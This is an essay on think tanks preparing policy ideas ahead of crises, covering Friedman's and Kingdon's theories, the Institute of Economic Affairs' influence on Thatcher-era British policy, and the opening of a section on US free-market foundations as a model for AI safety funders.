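# Preparing policy ideas before a crisis: think tanks, their funders and AI safety organizations

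## The strategy of keeping policies ready for a crisis

Some research organizations work out detailed policies years before any government wants them. They publish a proposal, defend it, revise it and get officials used to hearing about it, then wait for a crisis to discredit existing policy. Free-market economists in Britain and the United States made the method famous in the second half of the twentieth century. People with quite different politics have since adopted it, including people worried about advanced AI, for whom *The Milton Friedman Model of Policy Change* is a guide to working in Washington.

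### Friedman's argument

The best-known statement of the strategy comes from the University of Chicago economist Milton Friedman, in the preface to the 1982 edition of *Capitalism and Freedom*. It is often misdated; UNDP, the United Nations' development agency, dates it to 1962, when the book first came out. The date matters a little because the passage would have been a prediction in 1962, but by 1982 Margaret Thatcher and Ronald Reagan were in office and Friedman was writing as one of the winners about how ideas like his succeed.

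The passage is four sentences long, and each sentence makes a separate claim.

Friedman starts from the inertia of private life and especially government, which he calls "a tyranny of the status quo." Few political scientists would disagree. Signé (2026) reviews the research in *From agenda setting to policy adoption* and describes one cause of this inertia, the policy monopoly. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones coined the term for a stable arrangement that controls both how people define an issue and who gets a say in it. Policy can stay the same for a long time under such an arrangement, then change quickly once outsiders get in.

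The claim that only a crisis, "actual or perceived", produces real change is the shakiest of the four. Even the admiring essay on Friedman's model rates his framing about 90% right and objects to the word "only". The economist Bryan Caplan, quoted in *Having “ideas that are lying around”*, argues nearly the opposite, that reason gets its "most sympathetic hearing when things are running smoothly", because a calm public can think about improvements. Both may be right about different reforms. Perhaps small repairs go through in quiet times, while a large change to a system with powerful defenders needs a shock. But "real change" could then come to mean any change that needed a crisis, which would make the claim hard to test, though economists have tried with data from many countries.

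The third claim is that what people do in the crisis depends on the ideas "lying around" at the time. The whole strategy depends on this claim, because if governments in a crisis simply do what they already wanted to do, preparing proposals makes no difference. Pluralistic's *Ideas Lying Around* (2023), a blog post hostile to nearly everything Friedman stood for, concedes the point: "Friedman was right." The post also gives a less flattering reason for the theory's popularity, which is that Friedman's backers wanted to know how such unpopular ideas could ever prevail, and the answer that a crisis would come kept them donating. This explanation has some merit, since an organization waiting for a crisis can go a very long time without results and still honestly tell its donors that the plan is on track.

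Friedman concludes that the job of people like himself is to develop alternatives and keep them "alive and available" until the impossible becomes inevitable. To keep an idea alive, somebody has to update the figures, answer critics and train younger people to explain it. The same work can also be defensive. Mike Perry, whom *Having “ideas that are lying around”* also quotes, urges the technology industry to have its arguments and friendly media voices ready, because bad policy passes quickly once everyone feels something must be done.

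### What think tanks are and what they produce

A think tank studies public policy and tries to get its conclusions to policymakers. Most are non-profits funded by donations, grants and contracts. A lobby group also wants to change policy, but it starts from the interests of its members or clients and asks for votes on particular bills. A political party has to win elections, so it can rarely hold an unpopular position for twenty years, whereas a think tank can if its donors are patient. A university employs scholars who choose their own questions, answer to other scholars and don't have to finish their work in time for the government's budget.

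The four groups overlap, since staff move between them and some think tanks are very close to a political party. One reader commenting on *The Milton Friedman Model of Policy Change* describes think tanks as a bridge from academia to policy that can keep some academic rigor, but in the worse cases as thinly veiled ideological groups waiting for a more favorable political climate.

The Mont Pelerin Society, by contrast, had arguments for the free market but no policy proposals to give ministers, and it did not want any. The economist Friedrich Hayek founded it in 1947 so that intellectuals committed to the free market could meet and exchange views, and its founding statement ruled out propaganda and alignment with any party. According to The Nation's *Mountain Views*, a review of Angus Burgin's history of the society, Friedman became its president in 1970 and came to think that it should close.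 Free-market ideas were gaining ground, and the purpose of a secluded discussion club was no longer clear when two Washington think tanks, the Heritage Foundation and the American Enterprise Institute, were at work.

An organization can have a general argument, a specific proposal or a detailed plan ready for a crisis. Suppose a country lets dam owners inspect their own dams. A group of engineers there might make a general argument by publishing an essay against letting companies police themselves. They might publish a specific proposal for a public inspectorate that visits every large dam every two years and is funded by a small levy. Or they might draft a bill and its regulations, and list forty engineers willing to leave their jobs to run the inspectorate.

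A general argument can shape what a generation of officials takes for granted and stay useful for decades, but ministers need something more specific to act on. A draft bill gives them that, but it goes out of date as Parliament amends the laws it refers to and the people listed to help carry it out find other work. *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs* (Cairney, 2018) gives an example of a general argument without a detailed plan. British ministers warmly embraced the idea of "prevention", meaning that public services should step in early instead of reacting late. There was little discussion of how services would do this, and the commitment was too vague to put into operation.

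### Kingdon's three streams

Two years after Friedman's preface, the American political scientist John Kingdon published *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, a study of how subjects get onto the US federal government's agenda. Kingdon's multiple streams framework provides a mechanism for Friedman's third claim, and it doesn't depend on Friedman's beliefs about markets.

Kingdon built on the "garbage can" model of how organizations decide, which Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen proposed in 1972. In that model, problems, solutions, people and occasions for a decision come and go independently and combine in ways that nobody planned. In Kingdon's version, the solutions usually exist already and their advocates look for a problem to attach them to, whereas in the textbook account a government notices a problem, looks at the options and picks one.

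The *problem stream* is the process by which a bad condition becomes something that officials think they should act on. Governments face many bad conditions, and statistics, complaints about an existing programme or a sudden disaster can make one of them a higher priority. In the invented country, the ministry's own tables have shown overdue dam inspections rising for years, but hardly anyone has looked at them before a dam breaks above a village.

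Proposals develop in the *policy stream*, where officials, academics, legislative staff and interest-group analysts exchange ideas. Kingdon compares this to a "primeval soup" in which ideas collide and change, and most disappear. The survivors tend to be workable, affordable and acceptable to the specialists. The specialists need time to get used to a proposal, a process Kingdon calls "softening up", which takes years or decades for a major change. The engineers' first draft charged the levy to farmers, who objected, so the engineers moved it to electricity bills.

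The *politics stream* consists of the national mood, elections, changes of administration and pressure from organized interests. In this example, a new government has just taken office that has no obligations to the dam owners and wants to look competent.

When all three line up there is a policy window, a short period in which a major change becomes possible. Someone still has to join the streams, and Kingdon calls this person a policy entrepreneur, someone in or out of government who puts time, reputation and sometimes money into an idea in the hope of a later return. In the example, this is a retired inspector who has spent ten years getting to know the ministry's staff and who arrives with the bill the morning after the flood. The bill has to be ready because attention moves on. Once the window opens, Kingdon wrote in a passage that Cairney quotes, "it is too late to develop a new proposal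 from scratch". Without the engineers' bill, the minister appoints an inquiry, which reports eighteen months later, when the cabinet is busy with something else.

Kingdon compared entrepreneurs in Washington to surfers waiting for a big wave. Cairney reports that later studies of smaller settings found that they have more power there, as with London's congestion charge, where the mayor both framed the problem and was the audience for it. Cairney also says that importing a policy another country has already tried can shorten the softening up. But although most countries signed up to the same package of measures in the World Health Organization's tobacco convention, few had the conditions to adopt them, and in some almost nothing happened.

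Kingdon's original framework mostly covers how ideas get onto the agenda, not how they get adopted. Signé summarizes two revisions that address this. Nicole Herweg and colleagues split the policy window into an agenda window, which produces a proposal, and a decision window, in which vetoes and party numbers determine whether the proposal passes. Camilla Bakken Øvald argues that the agenda window often produces only a commitment, whose content is still open to bargaining. A think tank may therefore get its idea onto the agenda and see a different policy adopted.

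A more awkward objection is that the framework is loose enough to fit almost any story. Cairney, who thinks highly of it, complains that most scholars apply it superficially. Anyone who works backwards from a successful reform will find a problem, an earlier proposal, and a moment when the two were linked. Proposals that were just as ready but were never adopted are much harder to find.

### Windows with a date and windows without one

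Kingdon noticed that some windows open on schedule. When a law comes up for renewal, everything in it is negotiable for a few months. Legislators can arrange this deliberately with a sunset clause, which ends a law on a set date unless they renew it. Elections and annual budgets also create predictable windows. Other windows open unpredictably, such as when an airliner crashes or a fluke election result replaces the key decision-makers. A think tank can plan to have a bill finished in time for a scheduled window, but to be ready for an unpredictable one it has to pay people to keep its material current indefinitely.

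Howlett (1998), in *Predictable and Unpredictable Policy Windows*, used Canadian data to test how common the two kinds of window are. Howlett counted how often members of the federal parliament mentioned six subjects between 1977 and 1992: Native affairs, the constitution, drug abuse, acid rain, nuclear power and capital punishment. The monthly counts for all six showed regular cycles, not the noise that would be expected if attention depended on random shocks. Mentions rose around scheduled events such as the speech from the throne, in which a government sets out its programme, and clustered in the run-up to elections and just after them. The correlations with throne speeches were modest, between about 0.12 and 0.22. A subject could also come up because a related one was already under discussion. Mentions of Native affairs and of the constitution had a correlation of 0.52.

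This counts against the view that policymakers pay attention only when there is a crisis. It counts less against Friedman, because Howlett measured talk, while Friedman was writing about large changes in what governments do. Rare shocks can also occur alongside regular cycles, and Howlett allows that random windows may exist in other areas.

The standard term for an unpredictable crisis is "focusing event." *Policy Entrepreneurs, Crises, and Policy Change* (Petridou, Sparf and colleagues, 2024) adopts Thomas Birkland's definition, under which a focusing event is sudden, relatively rare, and either does harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm later. The harm falls, or could fall, on a particular place or group. Policymakers learn of the event at virtually the same time as the public, so officials have no head start in deciding what it means. A dam that leaks a little more each year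 meets almost none of these conditions, even if it eventually drowns many people.

Birkland writes of *potential* focusing events because nobody can know beforehand whether a given disaster will shift the agenda. Signé reports Birkland's finding that such events do not open policy windows automatically. Much depends on whether the causes are clear and whether organized groups are ready to use the event, typically by arguing that it would not have happened "if only" the government had done what they had been asking for. Other groups will argue the opposite. Petridou and colleagues add that calling something a crisis is a political act, since rivals compete to raise an issue or keep it off the agenda. Friedman's phrase "actual or perceived" also allows for a crisis that depends on how people see events.

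### How much changes, and for how long

Policy windows can lead to large or small changes. In a 1993 article on British economic policy between 1970 and 1989, the political scientist Peter Hall sorted policy changes into three orders. In a first-order change, the government keeps its goals and tools but adjusts a setting, such as an interest rate. In a second-order change, it keeps its goals but adopts a new tool, as Britain did in 1976 with cash limits on public spending. In a third-order change, the goals, tools and settings all change. Hall's example is Britain's move from Keynesian economics, which gave priority to employment and used government spending to protect it, to monetarism, which gave priority to controlling inflation and focused on the money supply.

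Hall called the shared assumptions behind a set of goals and tools a policy paradigm. Officials and their expert advisers can manage first- and second-order changes largely among themselves. Replacing a paradigm also involves politicians, the press and usually an election, because the experts disagree and somebody has to decide which of them to believe. Cairney points out that this is an exception to Kingdon's account, in which an idea ordinarily has to win over specialists before it can advance. In a crisis this deep, the established specialists lose their standing, and ideas they rejected for years can succeed without their support.

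The Overton window, named after Joseph Overton of the Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank in Michigan, is the range of policies that a politician can support at a given time without seeming extreme. It can shift slowly through years of argument or within a week because of a crisis.

When someone credits a think tank with a change of policy, there are three questions to ask. The first is what was ready before the crisis, which could be a general argument, a specific proposal, or a legal text with people to carry it out. The document's date matters, since a plan written after the event is little evidence of preparation. The second is who carried the proposal into government. There should be a named adviser, minister or civil servant who had it and was in a position to use it. The third is what lasted. A law that the next government repeals was a success for only a few years. If the opposition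 keeps the policy after taking power, it has probably changed what both sides take for granted.

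## The Institute of Economic Affairs and Britain's turn to the market, 1955 to 1990

Britain is the usual example of Friedman's strategy working. From 1955 the Institute of Economic Affairs (IEA), a small London think tank, published free-market papers that most economists ignored. The economy went badly wrong in the 1970s, and after 1979 Margaret Thatcher's government adopted many of the papers' recommendations. The order of events is undisputed, but how much the papers influenced the government's choices is harder to say and varies a good deal by policy.

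### Hayek's advice to Antony Fisher

The IEA's founder, Antony Fisher, had been a Royal Air Force pilot. In 1945 he read a condensed version of *The Road to Serfdom*, Hayek's warning that economic planning ends in tyranny, and went to the London School of Economics to ask Hayek what he should do about it. John Blundell, a later director of the IEA, tells the story in the Online Library of Liberty (2013). Fisher was thinking of going into politics, and Hayek advised him to set up an organization that would reach intellectuals with reasoned argument. Hayek later did not remember the conversation. Blundell believes Fisher's account, partly because Fisher remembered quaking as he passed the door of Harold Laski, a prominent socialist, on the way to Hayek's room.

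Either way, the advice fits Hayek's argument in his 1949 essay *The Intellectuals and Socialism*. Hayek claimed that socialism had always begun with theorists, and that intellectuals held it for decades before workers' parties took it up. He used "intellectuals" to mean "professional secondhand dealers in ideas" rather than original thinkers or experts. They included journalists, teachers, clergymen and broadcasters, along with doctors and scientists whom people respect on subjects outside their own field. In his account, these people decide which experts the public hears about. Since they can't judge a proposal on its technical merits, they judge it by how well it fits their general picture of the world. A socialist who can describe a whole future society therefore impresses them much more than a critic who shows that one particular scheme will fail.

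Hayek's remedy was a "liberal Utopia", a free-market programme bold enough to excite intellectuals and not limited to what seemed politically possible. He also warned of a risk that applies to any think tank. Free-market thinkers who had influence with officials had to stay "practical" to keep it, so they neglected the long-range thinking that would determine what officials could do in twenty years.

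Hayek thought that once the more active intellectuals accept a set of beliefs, its spread to everyone else is "almost automatic and irresistible." His theory does not include a crisis, whereas Friedman thought that ideas go unused until events force a change. Events in Britain give some grounds for choosing between the two theories.

Hayek had already gathered the people who might write such a programme. The Mont Pelerin Society first met in Switzerland in April 1947, for ten days. Those attending included the economists Ludwig von Mises, Lionel Robbins, George Stigler and Friedman, and the philosopher Karl Popper. Ralph Harris, the IEA's first full director, told PBS in 2000 that Hayek thought of them as survivors. The British politicians Enoch Powell, Geoffrey Howe and Keith Joseph attended meetings in the 1960s and 1970s, according to *The New Right Think Tanks and Policy Change in the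 UK* (Tesseyman, 1999). The work is a doctoral thesis that tries to measure what the think tanks achieved.

Fisher's money came from farming. After foot-and-mouth disease killed his cattle in 1952, he used the government's compensation to visit the United States, where he saw some 15,000 chickens in a single shed. He brought fertile eggs home disguised as Easter presents and eventually built one of Britain's largest poultry firms. In 1955 he founded the IEA with Oliver Smedley, a free-trade campaigner, in a room that cost £3 a week. Their first publication was George Winder's *The Free Convertibility of Sterling*, which argued for letting people change pounds into other currencies freely.

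### Short papers for journalists

Harris, an economics lecturer who had twice stood for Parliament as a Conservative, took over as director in January 1957. Arthur Seldon, a former student of Hayek's who had been a socialist as a teenager, soon joined him and edited the publications for about thirty years. The fullest account of how they worked is their own, in *A Conversation with Harris and Seldon* (Harris, Seldon and Erickson, 2001), the transcript of a filmed interview.

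The institute had a few thousand pounds a year, too little to put books in the shops, so it wrote for journalists on the serious newspapers, whose reviews would reach far more readers than the books themselves. Its papers were therefore about ten thousand words long, with footnotes and a reading list for students, in prose that a bright sixth-former could follow. Most of the authors were young academics, who were paid a hundred guineas each with no expenses. Journalists got a copy and an invitation to lunch. Seldon thought it took five to ten years to win over a few respected journalists, and ten or fifteen to have a noticeable influence.

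Seldon's instructions to authors came close to turning Hayek's essay into an editorial policy. Young economists would tell him they had left out some of the reforms their analysis supported because no government would consider them. Seldon replied that he was hiring them as scholars, not forecasters, and told them to put the reforms back in. Reason's *How To Move a Nation* (1987) reports that he also liked to compare the institute to artillery, which fired ideas at intellectuals from a distance and would never join the infantry fighting politicians at close quarters.

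The IEA was a charity with no party line, though its founders also considered appearances. Smedley wrote to Fisher that nothing in their literature should suggest a political bias, so he had drafted the institute's aims in "rather cagey terms." Harris and Seldon were more open, and Seldon's prefaces set out the free-market assumptions behind each paper. The institute's lunches drew people from several parties. According to The Spectator (1985), the guests had included most of Thatcher's cabinet as well as James Callaghan and Denis Healey, the leading figures in the Labour government she defeated.

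Basil Yamey's 1960 paper calling for the abolition of resale price maintenance was the institute's clearest early success. The practice let a manufacturer set the price at which shops sold its goods and cut off any shop that charged less. Shops with low costs could not pass on their savings, so customers paid more and inefficient shops survived. In 1964 Edward Heath, then the minister responsible, took an abolition bill through the House of Commons, and in 1994 he credited the paper at an IEA lunch. Tesseyman treats this as one of the very few cases in which a single report led directly to a law. But Parliament had already banned manufacturers from enforcing prices collectively in 1956, and by the early 1960s the new supermarkets were openly cutting prices. The historian Richard Cockett, who admires the IEA, says only that Yamey could claim some of the credit.

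In 1965 the new Labour government sent firms a questionnaire asking how much labour and timber they would need and how much they would export, intending to build a National Plan for the whole economy from the answers. Before the plan came out, John Brunner, a former socialist, predicted in a paper for the institute that it would fail because ministers had no means of achieving its totals. By Harris's account it collapsed within nine months. The paper did not lead to a new policy, but Seldon noticed that ministers began to take an interest in the institute at about this time.

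### From Heath's reversal to Thatcher's election

In 1970 the IEA seemed to have gained influence in government. Heath became prime minister promising less intervention in industry, and several ministers who knew the institute's work, including Joseph, Howe and Thatcher, joined his government. But Rolls-Royce went bankrupt in 1971 and the government nationalized it. Unemployment passed a million early in 1972, and Heath responded with tax cuts, new subsidies for industry and, in November, a legal freeze on wages and prices. The ministers who had read the IEA's papers "vanished without trace," in Cockett's phrase, quoted by Tesseyman. They stayed in their posts and went along with all these measures.

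This is evidence against Hayek's theory and mixed evidence for Friedman's. The ideas were available and had supporters in the cabinet, but when unemployment rose, the government did what its predecessors would have done.

Between October 1973 and January 1974, the oil-exporting countries roughly quadrupled the price of crude. British inflation reached almost 27% in the year to August 1975, while output fell and unemployment rose. Economists call this combination stagflation. It was especially damaging to Keynesian policy, because spending more to reduce unemployment would raise inflation, and spending less to reduce inflation would raise unemployment.

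In 1967 Friedman had told American economists that if a government kept trying to hold unemployment too low, inflation would accelerate and unemployment would rise again anyway. In 1970 the IEA published a lecture on monetary theory that he gave in London, so this general argument was in print before the inflation that made people want it. But the oil price also played a large part in that inflation, and Friedman's theory had not predicted its role.

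After Heath lost the election of February 1974, Joseph went back to the IEA. According to Seldon, Joseph had first called in 1964, after an earlier defeat, and the IEA had then heard nothing from him for ten years. Harris and Seldon gave him reading, and Alan Walters, later Thatcher's economic adviser, and the journalist Alfred Sherman went through the case for monetarism with him. Joseph later said that he had been converted to Conservatism only in April 1974 and had wrongly thought he was a Conservative before. He had known the arguments for a decade, so the failure of a government he had served in more likely changed his mind.

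Joseph's speeches that year turned this into a public quarrel with his own party. At Preston in September he argued that governments of both parties had caused inflation by printing too much money, out of an exaggerated fear of unemployment. His opponents took this as a call to put people out of work, and Powerbase's *Centre for Policy Studies*, a page on a campaigning website, still describes the speech that way. Joseph said that the official figures overstated how many people were looking for work, and that delay would lead to more job losses later. He might have challenged Heath for the leadership, but in October he gave a speech at Edgbaston suggesting that too many children were being born to poor and badly educated mothers, and the outcry ended his chances. Thatcher stood instead, and won in February 1975.

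Joseph and Thatcher had set up the Centre for Policy Studies in 1974, with Sherman running its research. Heath allowed it because he understood that it would study how markets worked in other countries. Its audience was narrower than the IEA's, since its founders wanted to convert the Conservative Party. Sherman wrote speeches for Joseph, and study groups of MPs, journalists and specialists worked on one subject at a time. Three groups, on health, energy and trade unions, were working before 1979, and there were sixteen by 1983. The party's official research department resented the Centre and spent years trying to neutralize it.

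The Adam Smith Institute, which Madsen Pirie and Eamonn Butler started a few years later, aimed its work directly at ministers and officials. Pirie compared the IEA to scientists and his own institute to engineers, whose job was to turn a principle into a scheme that could survive opposition from the people it would hurt. He thought that Heath had failed because he confronted organized interests head-on, and that a reformer should buy them off one at a time. On this account, a free-market idea could start as an IEA paper, gain support in the party through the Centre and become a workable scheme at the Adam Smith Institute. In practice, the same people wrote for all three, and few policies followed that sequence.

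Labour had begun to change course before the Conservatives took office. In September 1976, with the pound falling, the government asked the International Monetary Fund for $3.9 billion, the largest loan the Fund had yet made. In December it accepted the terms, which included spending cuts and limits on credit. Callaghan had told his party conference that spending your way out of a recession was no longer an option. Peter Jay, his son-in-law and the economics editor of *The Times*, drafted that passage, and the IEA had published a lecture of Jay's on inflation earlier the same year. This is a better example of Hayek's secondhand dealers at work than anything in Thatcher's circle. But ministers had little choice by then, and the lenders would have insisted on something similar even if Jay had written nothing.

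In opposition, the Conservatives still had no agreed policy on the trade unions, which had helped to bring Heath down. John Hoskyns, who had sold his computer business, and Norman Strauss, who worked for Lever Brothers, wrote a strategy for Thatcher and her colleagues. According to the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Economy* entry on the document, the final text is 69 pages long, and Thatcher received a draft in late October 1977 and probably annotated all of it. *Stepping Stones* (Hoskyns and Strauss, 1977) named the unions as the "one major obstacle" to national recovery. It mapped the causes of Britain's decline and argued that, because they reinforced one another, curing one at a time would fail. To illustrate what had gone wrong in industry, it compared the share of value added that went to wages and salaries, which was less than half at Toyota and over 90% at British Leyland, the state-owned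 carmaker.

Little of the document concerned legislation. Hoskyns and Strauss wanted a plan for persuading voters, and argued that a landslide would be useless if people had voted only out of annoyance at their standard of living. Unless voters rejected the alliance between Labour and the union leaders, they argued, the government would lack the authority to act. They also wanted to order the policies so that each made the next easier to carry out. Most shadow ministers were cautious, and Caines (2017), in *The Industrial Relations Nettle*, writes that James Prior, who wanted good relations with the unions, kept control of the policy. The strikes of early 1979, which Britons call the Winter of Discontent, then made reform appear inevitable. Lorry drivers, hospital porters and, in Liverpool, gravediggers stopped work. Hoskyns and Strauss had written more than a year earlier that the unions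 could become Labour's greatest liability, and they had become so by the election in May.

Two weeks after winning the 1979 election, Thatcher wrote to thank Harris for the work that "enabled us to rebuild the philosophy upon which our Party succeeded." She also made him a lord, and Harris (1979) replied that the honour had heartened the troops.

### Where the designs came from

The end of exchange controls is the IEA's best claim to have influenced policy. Since the war, Britons had needed permission to take more than small sums abroad, and anyone buying foreign shares had to bid for a limited pool of dollars. Winder had attacked such restrictions in 1955. Harris and colleagues describe a dinner in 1978 at which Friedman told Thatcher to abolish the controls. She was shocked and said all the money would flow out of the country. Howe, her first Chancellor of the Exchequer, abolished the controls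 in October 1979.

Harris's story gives Friedman too much credit. Hoskyns and Strauss had already proposed removing exchange controls in a document Thatcher received the year before. Harris also remembered the pound rising from a low of $1.20, a level it did not reach until the mid-1980s. North Sea oil probably mattered more than the dinner, because it was pushing the pound up so far that exporters were complaining, and letting money out of the country would relieve the pressure. Still, an idea from the IEA's first publication became policy 24 years later, and no government since has brought the controls back. It helped that abolition needed very little design, since Howe only had to stop enforcing the controls.

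Officials and ministers did the extensive design work that monetary targets required. Healey, Labour's chancellor, began publishing targets for money supply growth in 1976. In March 1980 Nigel Lawson, a junior Treasury minister, extended them into a four-year plan, under which a broad measure of money that included most bank deposits would grow by 7 to 11% in the first year and more slowly after that. It grew by nearly a fifth in the first year, partly because of the government's own reforms. The end of exchange controls let banks get round the limits on their deposits by lending from abroad, so the Treasury lifted the limits and the banks expanded. Friedman told a parliamentary committee in 1980 that the Treasury was controlling the wrong thing by the wrong method.

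Inflation did fall, from 22% in 1980 to under 5% in 1983, while unemployment passed three million. High interest rates, a strong pound and the recession can explain most of the fall in inflation without the money supply targets. Lawson, by then chancellor, suspended the target for broad money in 1985 and dropped it in 1987. Hall made the turn to monetarism famous as a change of paradigm, but by 1987 little of it was left except lower inflation as the first aim of economic policy.

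IEA authors had attacked the unions' legal privileges since the institute's first years. The most important was a 1906 immunity from claims for the damage their strikes caused. Prior's Employment Act of 1980 was mild. Norman Tebbit, who replaced him, exposed unions' funds to such claims in 1982, and an act of 1984 required a secret ballot before a strike. Ministers and their department drafted these laws, and they had learned from Heath, whose single large act of 1971 had united the unions against him. Labour kept most of the laws after 1997.

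Writers in the 1980s and 1990s often described these laws as the execution of a plan. Birks (2025), in *Margaret Thatcher's strategy for the British Trade Unions (1975–1983)*, asks whether they came from ideology or tactical opportunism. Prior was in charge at the start, which is evidence against a plan. Hoskyns and Strauss had supplied a reason to fight the unions and advice about when to do it.

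The sale of council houses may have changed more lives than any of Thatcher's other reforms, and it owed almost nothing to any think tank. It came from local councillors and party politicians looking for votes. Conservative councils such as Birmingham's had been selling homes to their tenants in the 1960s, and the Conservative Party promised a national scheme in 1974. The Housing Act of 1980 gave most council tenants of at least three years the right to buy at a discount of between a third and a half. About a million households had bought their homes by 1990. In 1983 Labour promised to end the compulsory sales, but it had dropped that promise by 1987.

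Many people contributed to the idea of privatization. In 1977 a Conservative group under Nicholas Ridley MP wrote a confidential report on the nationalized industries, and someone leaked it to *The Economist* a year later. According to kittensyzygy's *Ridley Report*, a web page with extracts from the text, the group wanted to break up the state's industries into independent units "which could eventually be denationalised." The Centre for Policy Studies also had a study group on the subject, and Archives Hub's *Centre for Policy Studies* lists its papers. Even so, the Conservatives promised only a few modest sales in 1979.

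The sale of British Telecom took privatization to a larger scale. The company needed billions to replace its old exchanges, and because the state owned it, its borrowing counted as government borrowing, which Lawson's plan was supposed to reduce. Once the company was sold, its borrowing would no longer count as the government's. Half the company went on sale in 1984, and more than two million people bought shares. Stephen Littlechild, an economist who had written a paper for the IEA in 1978, devised an essential part of the scheme. His rule limited a privatized monopoly's annual price rises to inflation minus a fixed percentage, so that it could increase profits only by cutting costs. The same rule later applied to gas, water and electricity.

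The Adam Smith Institute also claims credit for privatization. Pirie pointed out that each sale bought off the groups who might have resisted: managers became company directors, workers got shares at half price, and customers got reductions on their bills. This explains well why the sales were hard to oppose, but he published it in 1988, four years after the sale of British Telecom, and ministers may have worked out the tactic themselves.

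Tesseyman examined three other reforms and found that the think tanks had some effect on each, always as part of a looser group of allies. On bus deregulation, the most useful allies were two academics, Stephen Glaister and Michael Beesley, who had privileged access to the transport department. The Adam Smith Institute published a proposal for private prisons in 1984, and the government emphatically rejected it. When the institute published it again in 1987, the prisons were badly overcrowded, ministers were in a bitter dispute with the prison officers' union, and a committee of MPs had taken up the idea. The proposal became law in 1991. Someone had to have it ready, but its quality doesn't explain why it failed the first time and succeeded the second.

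### How much credit the IEA deserves

The strongest claims for the IEA's influence come from its supporters. Friedman, in a commentary printed with the interview by Harris and colleagues, wrote that without the IEA Thatcher might still have become prime minister but her reforms "would not have been politically feasible." The obituary of Harris in the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Lord Harris of High Cross* calls him decisive in converting the country's political consensus. Cockett's *Thinking the Unthinkable* (1994), the scholarly version of this view, argues that about fifty people did for free markets what the Fabian Society had done for socialism at the start of the twentieth century.

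Cockett's archival research is valuable, and even his critics rely on it, but they object to what he leaves out. One reviewer, quoted by Tesseyman, noted that the book doesn't cover the oil shocks or the Labour Party's divisions, without which Thatcher might not have had three terms. James Cornford, who ran a rival think tank on the left, called think tanks "the performing fleas of the body politic." The political scientists Andrew Denham and Mark Garnett thought that commentators had exaggerated the think tanks' influence and that politicians used them mostly to support what they already wanted to do.

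Daniel Stedman Jones, in *Masters of the Universe* (2012), gives the ideas more weight but argues that their success depended heavily on luck and on the collapse of the old policy. He also stresses that leaders on the left, Callaghan in Britain and Jimmy Carter in the United States, began the change. According to Angus Burgin's history of the Mont Pelerin Society, many of the founders in 1947 wanted a market economy with a fairly active state, and the simpler doctrine that Friedman took to the public came later. On this evidence, the society's members changed the idea as well as keeping it alive until someone wanted it.

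Graham Mather, who ran the IEA from 1987 to 1992, commissioned a survey of British academic economists. Most of them still held Keynesian views, after thirty years of IEA papers aimed at people like them. Mather concluded that free-market ideas had prevailed in policy, but that the institute's strategy might not have been the reason. Harris, Seldon and their allies opposed him until he resigned. If Mather was right, Hayek's plan to win over intellectuals failed, at least among economists. A few journalists and politicians did change their minds, and that was enough to change policy in a crisis.

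The proposals that failed support the same conclusion. Seldon cared most about the welfare state, and the institute published on it for decades. Denis Lees argued in the early 1960s that taxes could never pay for the health care people wanted and that Britain should move towards private insurance. From 1964 the institute ran surveys to show that people who said they would pay higher taxes for better services would often rather pay fees if offered the choice. Seldon's favourite scheme was the school voucher, public money that parents could spend at a school of their choice. Joseph, who became education secretary in 1981, wanted vouchers but gave them up in 1983. Seldon blamed a cabinet that thought they would win no votes. At a lunch in the mid-1980s, Harris and a group of professors pressed Thatcher to cut the welfare state back. She said she hadn't expected to leave the IEA so disheartened,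 and told them she couldn't do it and keep the voters with her.

These papers were as clear and as early as anything the institute wrote on inflation or the unions. The difference was that the 1970s had discredited Keynesian economic management, the nationalized industries and the union leaders, while most voters still liked the National Health Service. Preparation seems to have affected what ministers did about things that had visibly failed, but it did very little to persuade them that something popular was failing too. Blundell conceded something similar in 2001, when he asked why government was bigger if socialism was dead.

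### The poll tax and the Truss budget

Thatcher's government replaced a local property tax with the community charge, commonly called the poll tax, which was a flat charge on nearly every adult. Apart from rebates for the poorest, a cleaner paid the same as a duke in the same district. The government expected voters to punish wasteful councils if every voter shared the bill. *The Times* listed the tax among the Adam Smith Institute's victories, and a paper the institute published in 1985 recommended such a tax. By then, though, a team under the ministers Kenneth Baker and William Waldegrave had been working on the idea for months and had already taken it to Thatcher. Scotland got the tax in 1989 and England and Wales in 1990. Millions refused to pay, a demonstration in London became a riot, and the political damage helped to end Thatcher's premiership in November 1990. Her successor, John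 Major, soon announced a replacement.

If the Adam Smith Institute did influence the poll tax's design, it failed at the skill it advertised. Pirie's method was to give every affected group something in exchange, but the poll tax made many people worse off at once and billed each of them individually.

Liz Truss became prime minister in September 2022 with closer links to the IEA than any prime minister since Thatcher. She had called for a Tory revolution at the 2018 launch of Freer, an IEA offshoot, and one of her senior aides had worked for the institute. On 23 September her chancellor, Kwasi Kwarteng, announced about £45 billion a year in tax cuts, including the abolition of the top rate of income tax. He had already dismissed the Treasury's most senior official, and he published no independent forecast of the cuts' effect on government borrowing. The IEA's director welcomed the package.

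Investors reacted badly, and the pound fell to a record low of about $1.03. The price of long-term government bonds dropped so quickly that pension funds, which had borrowed against their bonds, had to sell more of them to raise cash, which pushed the price down further. The Bank of England stepped in on 28 September to stop the spiral. Kwarteng lost his job on 14 October, his successor reversed nearly all the tax cuts three days later, and Truss announced her resignation on 20 October.

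Her defenders say, correctly, that the pension funds had taken risks nobody had told her about. They also say that the Bank should have spotted the danger. But the tax cuts came without a spending plan, when inflation was about 10% and the government had just promised to hold down everyone's energy bills at enormous cost. Howe had also cut income tax in his first budget, in 1979, but he paid for much of the cut in the same budget by almost doubling the rate of VAT, the tax on sales. Two years later he raised taxes in the middle of a recession to reduce borrowing, and 364 economists publicly protested. Truss and Kwarteng copied the tax cuts from that period but not the tax rises that had reassured lenders.

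## The Olin, Scaife and Koch foundations and what AI safety funders can take from them

The IEA ran on a few thousand pounds a year in its early years, but American market liberals had much richer backers. From the 1970s, John M. Olin, Richard Mellon Scaife and Charles Koch funded professors, think tanks, law students and campaigners, and they kept doing so for decades. The largest donor to AI safety has studied this history to learn from it. The evidence on the funding's effects is also unusually good, because some of the money paid for a course for federal judges, and economists have checked how the judges ruled afterwards.

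### How the three funders worked

Olin built his family's gunpowder mill into a large chemicals company. The foundation he created in 1953 spent its first twenty years on ordinary gifts, such as grants to Cornell, where he had studied. After student protests at Cornell and other campuses, he decided in the early 1970s to use the money to defend free enterprise. He later appointed William Simon, a former Treasury secretary, to run the foundation.

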